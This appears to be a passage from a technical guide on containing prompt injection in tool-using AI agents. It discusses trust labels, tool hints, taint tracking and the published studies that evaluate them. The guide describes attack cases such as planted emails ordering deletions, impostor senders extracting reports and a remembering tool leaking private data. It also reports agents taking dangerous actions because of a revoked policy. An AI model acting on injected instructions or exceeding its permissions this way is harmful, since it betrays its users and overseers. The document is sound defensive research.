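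**Saving a draft** can be exempt because an unsent draft reveals nothing to an outsider. Costa's team likewise allows calendar events with no participants in an untrusted context. The exemption depends on what happens to the draft afterwards. In a shared mailbox, other people can read it. If another tool can later send a draft by its number, that call may contain no suspicious text, so the stored draft has to keep its untrusted label. A user can also complete the attack by sending the draft without checking the recipients.

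### Hints from the server

Developers who connect tools through the Model Context Protocol don't have to start from nothing. A server can attach hints to each tool that describe it as read-only, as destructive, or as "open-world", which means that it deals with systems outside a known, closed set. Microsoft proposes using them as a first classification:

- If a tool is read-only and not open-world, it can always run.
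- If it is read-only and open-world, it can run only when all its arguments are public.
- If it is destructive, a person may need to review every call.

These rules work for `search_mail`, `fetch_page` and `delete_file`, and for `run_command` if its author has declared it destructive. They don't settle how to treat `send_email`, `save_draft`, `create_event`, `share_file` and arguably `send_payment`, which change something without destroying anything. Hints alone might therefore distinguish a draft from a payment only by whether the tool is open-world. The developer still has to answer the four questions for most tools that take actions.

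The hints are also only as reliable as the server's author. Suppose the author marks a web fetcher read-only but omits the open-world hint, and the program treats the tool as closed. Under Microsoft's rules the fetcher can then always run, even when the context is untrusted and the address contains private mail, so the mail would leak even though the containment rule worked as written. The opposite error is less dangerous but more annoying. If the author marks a harmless tool destructive, the user has to approve every call to it, even in runs where the agent has read nothing untrusted. Microsoft also lets servers publish complete policies for their tools, and those could be wrong too if the author is careless or hostile.

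A malicious tool can keep an innocent description while its code does something else. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, built eight such tools by altering real open-source ones and mixed them with eight harmless tools. Their system treats a tool's description as untrusted and checks it against the tool's requests to the operating system, its behaviour in mock runs, and its source code. Without the source code, the system classified 88% of the 16 tools correctly. Adding the source code exposed more risky behaviour but also led the system to reject more harmless tools that simply had powerful functions.

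Sixteen tools are too few to establish a reliable error rate, and about two of them were still misclassified. For a tool from an unfamiliar server, the developer can use the hints to decide what to inspect first. The developer should still start with the strictest plausible condition and relax it after checking what the tool does. Limiting the tool's network access and credentials also helps when the classification is wrong.

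### When models write the classifications

Classifying a hundred tools by hand is slow, so a developer might ask a model to do it. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, tested this on 114 real tools from the GitHub, PostHog, LaunchDarkly and Sentry servers. Fifteen models each wrote a manifest, a file listing where each tool's data may go. Twelve were small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and three were recent Anthropic models. Each request gave the model one tool's name and a one-sentence description. In a second round, the models also saw the organisation's policy.

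These manifests specify the permitted readers for the permitted-flow policy, but do not decide which tools are sensitive. Under rules written by experts, 93 of the tools return data that should stay with the user or the organisation. Karunanithi counted an error when a manifest allowed that data to go anywhere on the network. To see what each error would allow, Karunanithi ran the manifests through two enforcement programs and tried to send data from each of the 93 tools to an attacker's address.

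| | Description only | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per restricted tool | 0.113 | 0.125 |
| Attacks blocked, on average | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| Models whose manifest left at least one path open | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

Blocking 87% to 89% of attacks sounds fairly good, but an attacker needs only one open path. If each entry is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − p)^S, where S now stands for the number of restricted tools. The chance of at least one hole is therefore

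1 − (1 − p)^S

If each entry has an 11.3% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among the seven restricted Sentry tools is 1 − 0.887⁷, or about 57%. Across all 93 tools, it is more than 99.99%. Keeping it to 5% for all 93 would require an error rate of about 1 in 1,800 per entry.

The formula predicts that nearly all 15 manifests would have a hole, but only nine did without the policy and six with it. It overpredicts because it assumes the errors are independent, when a few models made most of them. With the policy supplied, two small models made 155 of the 175 errors and nine models made none.

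The same error rate can affect many authors or few, depending on how the errors are distributed. Suppose ten authors each classify ten tools, and ten of the 100 classifications are wrong, an error rate of 10%. If the errors fall at random, about 65% of the authors will have at least one, but if one author makes all ten, only 10% will.

If each author has a personal error rate π, the chance of a hole is 1 − E[(1 − π)^S], where E means the average over authors. The curve (1 − π)^S bends upwards, so its average over different authors is at least as high as its value at their average error rate. Treating every author as average therefore overstates the chance of a hole. Karunanithi fitted a model of this kind, which predicted holes in 62% of manifests without the policy and 31% with it, compared with observed shares of 60% and 40%. The model was fitted to the same answers it was meant to explain,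 so the result supports the explanation but doesn't show how well the model would predict holes in new authors' manifests.

Clustering also explains why supplying the policy slightly raised the error rate but left fewer manifests open. Several models stopped making network errors, while Llama 3.2 went from 5 errors to 84.

Once they had the policy, the three Anthropic models made one error in 279 decisions, far better than the average. That error left a path open in Claude Fable 5.1's manifest, even though the manifest blocked 92 of 93 attacks. The other two models made no network errors, so allowing data onto the network only when all three agreed would have left no path open in this test. This rule might also block more legitimate transfers, but Karunanithi did not measure that.

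To steal data through an open path, an attacker still has to find it and get the agent to use it. The error rates apply only to labels for returned data, but a list of sensitive tools has the same weakness, because omitting one dangerous tool may be enough to leave a path open. A developer can look for such gaps by trying to send data from every restricted tool through every outgoing channel. In Karunanithi's simulated catalogues of 200 tools, with an 8% error rate and independent errors, tests of web requests alone found a hole in about 30% of catalogues. Tests that also covered email and files found a hole in 99%.

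### Listing dangerous commands

Some guardrails refuse particular calls that look dangerous instead of covering a whole tool. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested one on agents with a memory that stores facts between sessions. The memory held a revoked company policy that permitted a risky action, along with the current policy that forbade it. The agents could use a file reader, a shell, an outgoing channel and an approved interface. All were decoys that recorded each attempt without touching anything real. Nine models each went through four scenarios ten times, for 360 runs under each defence.

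The agents used a dangerous tool in 62 runs with no defence, and also in 62 with a guardrail that refused dangerous shell commands. The guardrail failed because it didn't class most of the harmful actions as dangerous. It refused a command in only 9 runs, and the agents got around none of those refusals. Withholding the revoked policy from the agents reduced the number of runs in which they used a dangerous tool to 8.

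This experiment had no attacker. The bad instruction was the organisation's own old policy, which a program would probably label as trusted, so a containment rule that waits for untrusted input would not have stopped these actions either. The result is more relevant to how a developer writes the condition on `run_command`. A developer who lists forbidden commands has to anticipate every harmful one. Applying the condition to the whole tool avoids this, but the assistant will then need approval for harmless commands too, such as listing the files in a folder after reading an email.

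## Deciding which inputs count as untrusted

Most of the conditions chosen for the ten-tool assistant depend on whether its context is trusted, so even a well-written condition can fail if the label is wrong. If the program marks a planted email as trusted, `delete_file` will run on the attacker's instructions. If it marks the company's holiday calendar as untrusted, the user has to approve deletions that no attacker could have influenced.

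### Who could have written this?

A developer can settle most labels by asking who could have written the content. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) apply a strict version of this test to an agent that looks at a screen and clicks. They count part of a web page as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it shows. The time on a forum post counts as user-generated because the poster chose when to post, but the word "created" in front of it does not.

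| Input | Who could have written or changed it | Trust label |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | the site's owner, commenters, advertisers | untrusted, unless the developer trusts the owner and nobody else can add text |
| Email from outside | the sender | untrusted |
| Colleague's email that quotes an outsider | the colleague and the outsider | untrusted |
| Issue in a private repository | everyone with access, and anyone whose text they paste in | depends on who has access and what they paste |
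| Database row typed in by a customer | the customer | untrusted |
| The agent's own stored notes | the model, influenced by what it had read | the context label when it wrote the note |

Strictly, a colleague's email is untrusted even if it quotes no one, because the colleague is neither the user nor the developer. Many developers will want to add colleagues to the trusted list. That is reasonable for text the colleagues write themselves, but not for forwarded threads. The program can't reliably remove the quoted text, because anyone can imitate or omit the marks that show a quotation.

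A person's messages remain untrusted even when the user names that person in the task. In one test by Seip and colleagues, the user tells the agent to ask a coworker, Mike Chen, how to make a certain text editor the default, and his reply contains a planted instruction.

Whether a database entry counts as trusted depends more on who wrote it than on who owns the server. Microsoft gives "internal database" as an example of trusted data, which is right for a price list that only employees edit but wrong for a column of delivery instructions that customers fill in.

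Stored notes are easy to misclassify as trusted because the agent wrote them. Suppose the agent reads a planted email on Monday and saves a note that invoices should go to a new address. On Tuesday it starts with an empty context and reads the note. If the program trusts the agent's notes, the rule won't stop the agent from sending invoices to that address. The program should store the context label with the note and apply it again whenever the agent reads the note.

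Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, tested the equivalent for confidentiality labels. One call to a tool stored an item from a personnel file, and a later call with only public inputs retrieved it. The program blocked the item from being sent to a public destination when it had saved the label with the item, but allowed the transfer when that feature was off.

### One label for the mailbox, the email or the field

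Suppose the mail tool returns each email as JSON, a text format made of named fields:

```json
{
  "from": "priya@company.example",
  "received": "2026-10-05T09:14:00Z",
  "body": "The supplier asks us to delete the old contract. They wrote: ..."
}
```

An outsider could have written part of an email's body, so the developer should treat the body as untrusted. The developer can trust the time of receipt because the company's own mail server writes it. The sender supplies their own address, so the developer should trust it only if the mail server has verified it and it exactly matches an entry in the company's contact directory.

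A familiar sender name is not enough to make an email trustworthy. Seip and colleagues ran ten difficult attacks against two recent Anthropic models. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten, but two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. Both were emails from an address that resembled a colleague's, and each time the model sent a sales report to the impostor.

Microsoft has proposed a format for attaching labels to individual fields. For this email, they could be:

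```json
{
  "$": {"integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": "private"},
  "$.from": {"integrity": "trusted", "confidentiality": "private"},
  "$.received": {"integrity": "trusted", "confidentiality": "private"}
}
```

The `$` stands for the whole email, and its label covers every field that has no label of its own. If the mail tool later adds a subject line, that field starts out untrusted. If a developer instead marked the whole email trusted and only the body untrusted, the new subject line would be trusted even though outsiders write subject lines too.

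Whether labels apply to the whole mailbox, each email or each field affects which later calls go through. In the table below, `share_file` and `delete_file` still need a trusted context. The program also keeps untrusted content away from the main model unless the task requires it.

| What gets a label | "Share the rota with the colleagues who emailed me today" | "Delete the file Priya names in her email" | Planted order to delete a file, quoted in Priya's email |
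|---|---|---|---|
| The source: all mail is untrusted | stops | stops | stops |
| Each result: colleagues' emails are trusted | runs | runs | runs |
| Each field: verified senders and dates are trusted, bodies are not | runs | stops | stops |

Labelling each email allows both honest requests, but also the attack, because the outsider's words get Priya's label. Labelling each field stops the attack and still allows the first request, which needs only addresses and dates. It doesn't allow the second, because the file name comes from an email body that an outsider could have influenced.

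Field labels help much less in the simplest agent, where the model reads the whole JSON text, so the body makes the context untrusted however the developer labels the other fields. The labels help only if the program shows the model some parts of a result and withholds others. Microsoft's framework can do this if the tool returns the parts as separate items. The `read_issue` tool in its triage example puts the title, body and author into one item with a single untrusted label, so a developer who copies the example gets no benefit from the feature.

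### Public and private repositories on GitHub

GitHub's MCP server can attach one label to each result if the client requests it. According to Microsoft, which worked with GitHub on the feature, the server labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This rule is easy to apply because the server already has each repository's visibility setting.

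In the triage example, GitHub's labels would remove one false block and introduce another. The README of a public repository would now count as public, so reading it would no longer stop the agent from posting a thank-you comment. But the README would also count as untrusted, even though only the project's maintainers can change it. If the user describes a typo and the agent reads only the README, GitHub's labels would block the correction, which the original labels allow.

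GitHub's trusted label for private repositories is riskier because it covers text from anyone who can get it into them. Microsoft's own `read_issue` example marks every issue untrusted, even in a private repository. For a repository with three members, GitHub's choice seems better, because the agent doesn't need approval to fix a bug that a teammate reported.

If a support team copies customers' bug reports into a private repository, any instructions planted in those reports become trusted, and the agent can change files because of them. The same wrong label can also let the agent publish private code, because Microsoft's policy for coding assistants blocks a public post only if the context is both private and untrusted. The developer can prevent both problems by labelling imported reports untrusted, whichever repository they are in.

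How much to trust a site also depends on the task. Seip and colleagues accept GitHub as a reference for checking the names of software repositories, even though strangers write much of its content. They acknowledge that an attacker could in principle manipulate it, but some of their tasks would be impossible without it.

### Tools that nobody labelled

A developer who connects dozens of tools will probably forget to label a few. In its May 2026 announcement, Microsoft says its framework treats output from unlabeled tools as trusted and public, and asks users whether untrusted would be a better default. Microsoft's reference documentation, however, lists the default as untrusted and public, with a setting to change it.

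One passage in the documentation gives a third answer, that an unlabelled tool's result takes the combined label of the tool's inputs. If the user typed a web address, the page there would then count as trusted, whoever wrote it.

A developer should set the default explicitly rather than rely on any of these, then test it by having the agent call an unlabelled tool followed by a tool that requires a trusted context. If the second call runs without an approval request, unlabelled results count as trusted.

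The best argument for an untrusted default is that people notice labeling mistakes. If the default is trusted and the developer forgets to label a web fetcher, everything works normally until someone plants an instruction in a page. As with the classifications that Karunanithi tested, an attacker needs only one gap. If the default is untrusted, a forgotten label causes unnecessary approval requests, and somebody is likely to complain.

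There may be many of those requests, though. Suppose the tool that returns today's date has no label, and the user asks the assistant to delete last month's drafts. The assistant looks up the date, which makes its context untrusted, so the program stops every deletion. Using an unlabelled calculator or staff directory would have the same effect. In a company with hundreds of unlabelled internal tools, nearly every run could end in approval requests, and the developer might give up on the rule.

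An untrusted default still seems the better choice, provided the developer introduces it gradually. Microsoft's framework has a dry-run mode that tracks labels without blocking anything and is meant to show which calls the rule would have blocked. The developer can use it to find the harmless tools that would cause the most false blocks and label them before turning the rule on.

Neither default protects secrets, because both treat unlabelled results as public. If the triage agent had an unlabelled tool for looking up salaries, the cap on `post_comment` wouldn't stop the agent from posting salaries on a public issue. Treating unlabelled results as private would prevent this, but the agent would then need approval to post publicly after using any unlabelled tool.

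### Inferring labels from a tool's hints

The hints that servers attach to their tools can supply labels as well as conditions. Microsoft suggests marking results as untrusted if they come from open-world tools and as private if they come from tools that require a login. It also gives each result the labels of the call's arguments, because it assumes that anything in the arguments may reappear in the result.

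The table applies this method to four tools. The hints are ones a server's author might choose, and the arguments are all trusted and public.

| Tool | Open-world? | Login? | Inferred label | Is the trust label right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web fetcher | yes | no | untrusted, public | yes |
| Clock | no | no | trusted, public | yes |
| Mailbox search | no | yes | trusted, private | no, strangers write much of the mail |
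| Customer database | no | yes | trusted, private | no, customers type some of the fields |

The last two go wrong because the open-world hint describes which systems a tool deals with. A company mailbox is a single known system, so the developer of a tool that reads it can correctly leave the hint off, even though outsiders may have written most of the mail. Requiring a login has the same weakness, because it limits who can read the mailbox, but anyone who knows the address can still send mail to it.

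For a tool that reads private data, the developer should therefore ignore an inferred "trusted" label until someone has checked who can write to the source. An inferred "untrusted" label is safer to accept, since a wrong one can only cause false blocks.

### What worst-case labels cost

A tool that runs on someone else's server may store data from earlier calls and include it in later replies. Suppose an agent sends a salary sheet to a remote summarising tool and later sends it a press release. If the program labels the second reply based only on the second call, it will treat the reply as public even if the server has included some of the salaries in it.

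Aun and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL, a research system that tracks labels on data. They gave it a tool that stored a private email from one call and returned it in the next. CaMeL labelled the returned email public and allowed it to be sent to an untrusted recipient, though it blocked sending the same email directly. The failure happens only if the developer has declared that the tool has no side effects.

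The safe alternative is for the program to give every reply from a server a worst-case label, which covers all the data the developer's policy allows that server to receive. If the summarising tool may receive personnel and finance data, the program labels all its replies as both, including its summary of the press release.

Aun and colleagues compared the two approaches on remote tools. They planted random marker strings in protected documents so that they could detect leaks.

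| | Label from the current call | Worst-case label |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that remembers earlier data: marker strings leaked | 2 | 0 |
| Honest tool: public posts completed | 2 | 0 |
| Honest tool: public posts blocked | 1 | 3 |

The worst-case label stopped the leak, but it also blocked every public post that used the honest tool. With only three posts, the test shows that false blocks can stop some kinds of work entirely, but a developer can't use it to estimate what share of calls would be lost.

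These labels also concern confidentiality, so the experiment did not measure how many false blocks would result from marking all remote results untrusted. The number of blocked posts depends on what the server may receive. If the developer gives the summarising tool only public documents, its worst-case label is public and none of these posts would be blocked. Restricting what a remote server receives wouldn't make its results more trustworthy, because its owner could still control what they say.

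### Separating a site from its users on a screen

An agent that works through screenshots has no separate fields to label as trusted or untrusted. The same image may contain a site's own "Delete" button and a stranger's comment that looks like a button. Seip and colleagues hide the page's content by default and uncover only the parts they can show to be the site's own. The browser's menus and address bar stay visible. The user has to list the trusted sites in advance, which leaves people who post content on those sites as the remaining attackers.

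The system decides what to uncover using the accessibility tree, a description of the screen's elements that programs such as screen readers rely on. A model receives the tree with every piece of text replaced by its length, then proposes rules such as "trust the top navigation bar". Because the model can't see the text yet, nobody can influence the rules by writing on the page. The model then checks the rules against the real text, but the system only lets it delete rules.

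Further safeguards apply while the agent is running:

- The program drops any rule that would mark more than half of a page's elements as trusted, except for rules that deliberately cover a whole page.
- If a trusted element contains text of four or more characters that also appears in an untrusted one, the program hides both.
- An element inherits trust from its container only if it lies inside that container on the screen.
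- If the program can't work out what to hide after three retries, it ends the run.

The program makes an exception for files that the user created, which it lets the model see. It also lets the model see short values in fixed formats, such as prices, dates and counts, because they have no room for an instruction. An attacker can still show the model a false price, and Seip and colleagues themselves argue that a single bit of untrusted information can be enough to steer a model's decision.

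They tested the labels on 160 screens from 18 web domains and 13 desktop applications, containing 20,744 elements they had labelled by hand. On the web pages, they compared their method with an earlier one that hides only what a model marks as untrusted.

| Default and labelling model | Untrusted free text left visible | Trusted elements hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Hide by default, GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 56.3% |
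| Hide by default, Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 76.9% |
| Show by default, GPT-5.6-Luna | 36.7% | 4.7% |
| Show by default, Qwen3.8-27B | 44.1% | 5.2% |

This is the same choice as the default for unlabelled tools. Showing elements by default left more than a third of the dangerous text visible, far too much for a rule that assumes visible content is trusted. Hiding them by default hid all of the dangerous text but also more than half of the harmless elements.

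Many of the 6,467 pieces of untrusted free text across all 160 screens come from the same few sites, so the zero is less certain than a sample of that size would normally make it. The zero also depends on using the right rules for each page. When the researchers applied rules from one type of page to another on the same site, 4.8% of the untrusted free text became visible. Their agent avoids this by reusing rules only on pages whose addresses follow the same pattern.

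The complete protected agent resisted every attack in 185 test tasks with both models. An ordinary screen agent fell for 38% to 46% of the attacks in the two harder groups of tasks. When there were no attacks, the protected agent completed far fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it completed 49.5% of 99 web tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 91.9%. On 36 mostly desktop tasks, the protected agent completed 38.9% and the ordinary agent 58.3%.

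Labelling errors explain only part of that loss. Some runs failed because the agent couldn't find a hidden button, such as one to sort flights by price or cancel a calendar event, and more accurate labels might fix those failures. Others failed even though the labels were right. In one task, the user asks the agent to send $100 to a supermarket, and the account number appears only in an untrusted part of the page. The protected agent had nothing trusted to check the number against and did not make the payment. The ordinary agent made the payment, but it could not have detected it if someone had changed the number.

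## Tracking what the untrusted input has influenced

After the program has labelled an email untrusted, it must also label whatever the model writes next, such as a summary of the email or a request to delete a file. The usual method is to assume that the model used everything it had read. This is safe, but it also blocks calls that the email did not influence. Several research systems instead estimate which inputs a call depended on. This could reduce false blocks, but a wrong estimate can let an attack through.

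### The join rule

Costa and colleagues apply the join ⊔ from the trusted-action policy to anything derived from several inputs, so the result takes the most restrictive label. With U for untrusted, the rule for trust labels is:

- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
- U ⊔ U = U

Whenever a message with label ℓ enters the history, the program applies the rule and changes the context label from c to c ⊔ ℓ. No join turns U back into T, so one untrusted message makes the context untrusted for the rest of the run. Everything the model writes, including its tool calls, takes the context label. The result of a call takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any data the tool may have read.

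Costa and colleagues also describe a more detailed trust label, which lists everyone who could have written the content. The join of two labels is the union of their lists. If Priya could have written one document and Marco another, a summary of both has the label {Priya, Marco}. A developer could let `create_event` run when only colleagues are on the list, but require a shorter list for `send_payment`. With only T and U, the developer has to decide once, for all tools, whether colleagues count as trusted.

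### Six calls in one run

Suppose the user asks the ten-tool assistant, in one request, to delete last year's rota, look up when a trade fair opens and put the date in the calendar, delete the old budget, and share this year's rota with Priya. If the fair has sold out, the assistant should also delete the team's booking form. The fair's website is harmless, but the program labels it untrusted because the user doesn't control it.

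| Step | Call | Context label before the call | Did the website influence the call? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `delete_file`, last year's rota | trusted | no | runs the call |
| 2 | `fetch_page`, the fair's website | trusted | no | runs the call and labels the result untrusted |
| 3 | `create_event`, with the opening date and no participants | untrusted | yes, it supplied the date | runs the call, because nobody else sees the event |
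| 4 | `delete_file`, the old budget | untrusted | no | stops the call |
| 5 | `share_file`, this year's rota with Priya | untrusted | no | stops the call |
| 6 | `delete_file`, the booking form | untrusted | yes, it settled whether to delete | stops the call |

The program stops steps 4 and 5 because of over-labelling, which many papers call label creep. The user named both files and the recipient, and the website was irrelevant to both calls. Both would have run if the agent had made them before step 2. Approving step 4 doesn't unblock step 5, because an approval covers only one call and doesn't change the context label.

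Step 6 is also a false block, but its label is correct because the website determined whether the deletion happened. The call contains no text from the website, since the user named the booking form, yet anyone who could edit the website could trigger the deletion by announcing that the fair had sold out. Better tracking would unblock steps 4 and 5, but step 6 would still need a person's approval even if tracking were perfect.

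### Why the method is sound, and why it over-labels

A tracking method is sound if it never labels a call trusted when untrusted input influenced it. The join rule is sound because, during a run, only the history can influence the model, and the program has joined the labels of everything in that history. If the context label is still trusted, the history contains nothing untrusted. The same is true of tool results, because the program joins the labels of everything a tool may have read.

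The argument fails if a source is mislabeled, or if a tool keeps data that the program doesn't track. Aun and colleagues exploited the second gap in CaMeL with a tool that stored a private email between calls.

For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove a narrower property called explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of calls, private data cannot change what the agent writes to public places. The choice of calls can still reveal a little about that data. A stronger property, non-interference, would prevent this, but the program would have to refuse almost any publicly visible write after the agent had read something private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

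The model reads its whole history before each call, and nothing in the call shows which parts it used, so the program assumes it used all of them. This assumption keeps the method sound but also causes over-labelling. The problem is worst in long runs, because more calls come after the first untrusted message. Hiding untrusted content from the main model avoids part of the problem, but it requires a different kind of agent.

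Some of the caution is unnecessary. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran prompts from 2,103 groups of related open-source code repositories on four small open models. Between 12% and 14% of the values that programs inserted into those prompts had no visible effect on the output. These were single model calls in ordinary programs, so the share could be very different for an agent with a long history.

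### A label for each stored note

Over-labelling lasts longest when an agent saves notes, because the label stays on the note after the run ends. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an operating-system layer for agents that labels each note separately. They say that giving every note the joined label of its whole session is sound but "unusable".

Their example is a session containing a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and an excerpt from a web page (untrusted and public). The join of the three labels is untrusted and secret. If the program stores that label with every note, a later run that needs only the preference starts out untrusted and can't post anything publicly.

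AgentKernel assigns labels in five steps:

1. It divides the conversation into segments with known sources.
2. It picks out the items that might be worth remembering.
3. For each item, it finds the segments that support it.
4. It searches for the least restrictive label that still supports the item, allowing for a small loss of usefulness.
5. It keeps every label that the search can't improve on.

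The last step can leave an item with more than one label. Suppose a delivery date appears both in a colleague's private email and on a public web page. The email justifies the label "trusted, private", the page justifies "untrusted, public", and neither label is less restrictive than the other.

The risk is that the program matches an item to the wrong segment. An attacker could write on a web page, in the user's style, that invoices should go to a new address. If the program attributes the resulting note to the user, it stores the attacker's text as a trusted preference. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that text written to blur the boundaries between segments can produce labels that are too lenient, a problem that session-wide labels avoid. As a further safeguard, they have the operating system limit the files and network connections each tool can use. Those limits wouldn't stop a payment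 tool from paying the wrong account through its normal connection.

"Unusable" also seems too strong for short runs. In the AgentDojo tests by Kolluri and colleagues, an agent using GPT-5 and a single context label finished about two-thirds of its tasks with at most one approval. The word better describes notes that an agent keeps for months, since nearly every long session will include something untrusted. Even for those notes, separate labels help only until the agent reads an untrusted one, because the join rule then makes the new run untrusted too.

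### RTBAS: removing what the next call doesn't need

To reduce over-labelling within a run, the program has to work out which earlier messages matter to the next call. Costa and colleagues point to a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for the messages that influenced a response, then has the model write the response again from those messages alone. The new response can have a more lenient label because the model wrote it without seeing the rest. According to Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, that search needs 16 to 64 extra model calls when there are four to six levels of labels. Their system replaces the search with one screening step:

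1. The program divides the history into regions and keeps a label for each.
2. A screener marks the regions that matter for the next response or tool call.
3. The program blanks out the other regions.
4. The model works from what remains.
5. The call takes the join of the labels on the remaining regions.
6. If the label satisfies the policy, the call runs. Otherwise the program asks the user.

In the trade-fair run, a correct screener would blank out the website before step 4, so the old budget could go without an approval, but it would keep the website for step 6. In a similar example from Zhong's team, a user asks an agent to find a lamington recipe and buy any special ingredients. The website determines what the agent buys, so the program needs the user's confirmation even if the screener works perfectly.

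The team built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the history and judges which regions matter. The other is a small neural network that uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it produces each new piece. Attention data isn't available for commercial models, so the team fed the text of recorded runs from GPT-4o and Claude agents to a small open model, OPT-125m, and used its attention instead.

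They scored 3,424 pairs of inputs and tool calls from 0 to 1. Between 74% and 86% of unrelated pairs scored below 0.2, but so did 14% of related pairs in the GPT-4o runs and 44% in the Claude runs. A simple cut-off at 0.2 would therefore have removed the labels from nearly half of the inputs that influenced Claude's calls.

In 2025 tests on AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policies and lost less than 2% of task completion under attack. In all but one task on the RTBAS team's own benchmark of accidental leaks, it ran the same calls without confirmation as an ideal system that knew the true dependencies. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the numbers are out of date, but they suggest that an agent can work nearly as well without parts of its history.

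### NeuroTaint and the TaintBench results

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which checks for the influence of untrusted input after a run has finished. It can't block a call, but an investigator can use it to find the source that led to one.

NeuroTaint records sources, stored notes and sensitive calls in a graph that it keeps between sessions. For each sensitive call, it searches the arguments for traces of an earlier source: a random marker it had added to the source, shared strings, text with a similar meaning, and matches with individual chunks of a long source. If it finds no trace, it gives a model two versions of the history, one with neutral text in place of the source, and the model judges whether the agent would still have made the call. This test is meant for cases like step 6, where a website affects a decision without leaving any text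 in the call.

The team also built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of them, outside content is supposed to reach or influence a sensitive call, and in the other 200 it isn't. GPT-4.1 mini ran the agent, and a scenario counted as flagged if the detector flagged it in at least three of five runs.

A miss is a failure to flag one of the first 200 scenarios, and a false alarm is a flag on one of the other 200. Neither depends on whether the agent did any harm, so flagging a dangerous action that the outside content didn't cause counts as a false alarm.

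NeuroTaint missed 13 influences and raised 16 false alarms. Cai's team also ran FIDES, the system that Costa's team designed, and recorded 92 misses and 106 false alarms. Their recall figures give this breakdown of the misses:

| Evidence that connects the source to the call | Scenarios | NeuroTaint misses | FIDES misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marker, copied exactly | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Shared strings | 45 | 0 | 9 |
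| Similar meaning | 85 | 10 | 45 |
| A fragment of a long source | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Only the effect on the agent's decision | 40 | 3 | 23 |
| Total | 200 | 13 | 92 |

The FIDES column doesn't fit the method that Costa and colleagues describe. Cai and colleagues treat FIDES as a search for known paths from a source tool to a sensitive tool, and write that it can't detect influence on a decision. Under the join rule, any call made after an untrusted message is untrusted, even if it contains none of the message's text. Within a single run, correct labels would therefore catch every copied marker and every influence in the last category.

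The version of FIDES that Cai's team ran also flagged nothing on four frameworks (Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern), which account for 40 of its 92 misses. That looks more like a set-up problem than a limit of the join rule. A faithful version would probably have missed far fewer influences and raised more false alarms, because it would flag every scenario in which an untrusted source came before a sensitive call.

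Some of the misses may fall outside FIDES's threat model, in which Costa's team assumes that attackers can alter only untrusted sources. Cai and colleagues report misses in what they call "trusted-source" settings. If the harmful content came from a source labeled trusted, FIDES wasn't designed to stop it. The breakdown by evidence doesn't separate these cases.

In another 30 scenarios, the influence of untrusted input passes from one session or agent to another. These are harder to classify because Costa's formal model keeps labels on stored data. Its guarantee assumes that memory tools save those labels, so it covers only the tools that do.

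NeuroTaint's own score also needs some caution, because TaintBench tests the three kinds of influence that its makers designed NeuroTaint to find. They fixed the scenarios and labels before comparing the detectors, but their settings include a similarity threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies", compared with 0.60 for ordinary comparisons. If those policies belong to the scenarios without influence, NeuroTaint required a higher similarity to raise an alarm in the scenarios where any alarm would be false. A user auditing real runs couldn't set the threshold that way, because they wouldn't know in advance which runs had been influenced.

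The two systems scored almost the same on two benchmarks from other teams, InjecAgent and part of ToolEmu, although those benchmarks label whether an action is unsafe rather than whether untrusted input influenced it.

The result also depends on the model that runs the agent. NeuroTaint flagged 55% of the scenarios designed to contain an influence when the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 94% on GPT-4.1 mini. Part of the drop occurs because TaintBench labels scenarios rather than individual runs, so it counts a miss even when the agent ignored the planted text and there was no influence to detect.

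### Sightline: measuring attention after the call

Xu's team built a tool called Sightline to estimate influence and to control how often the estimate misses real influence. After the model produces an output, such as a tool call, Sightline passes the recorded prompt and output through the model again. A model has many attention units, called heads, and Qwen3-8B has 1,152. For each head, Sightline measures the attention each input received while the model was producing the output. It records the average, the peak, and the input's share of the attention to the whole prompt.

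High attention to an input doesn't prove that the model used it. For example, a model may attend strongly to the mark that separates two documents without the mark affecting its answer. Sightline therefore combines the measurements in a logistic regression (a weighted sum) trained on examples that three commercial models labelled. Each input gets a score, and the input keeps its label if the score reaches a threshold.

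The threshold comes from a set of known influences. The researchers choose an acceptable miss rate α, draw one real influence from each of n groups of examples, and sort the scores. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

With 1,000 groups and α = 1%, k is 10. If a new influence comes from the same distribution as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001. So the chance that it falls below the tenth smallest is at most 10/1,001, or just under 1%. At this setting, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the unneeded labels in the ordinary programs, depending on the model.

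For agents, Xu and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo runs in which a Qwen3-8B agent was under attack, testing 120 tool-call turns with α = 5%. Sightline removed 50.0% of the over-labelling and missed 3.9% of the real influences. The next best method removed 38.3% of the over-labelling, and the team's own version of RTBAS's attention screener removed at most 15.7%.

They then applied a policy that blocks any call with side effects if it carries an untrusted label. The policy blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. This is encouraging, but even if the calls were independent, the true failure rate could still be about 8%.

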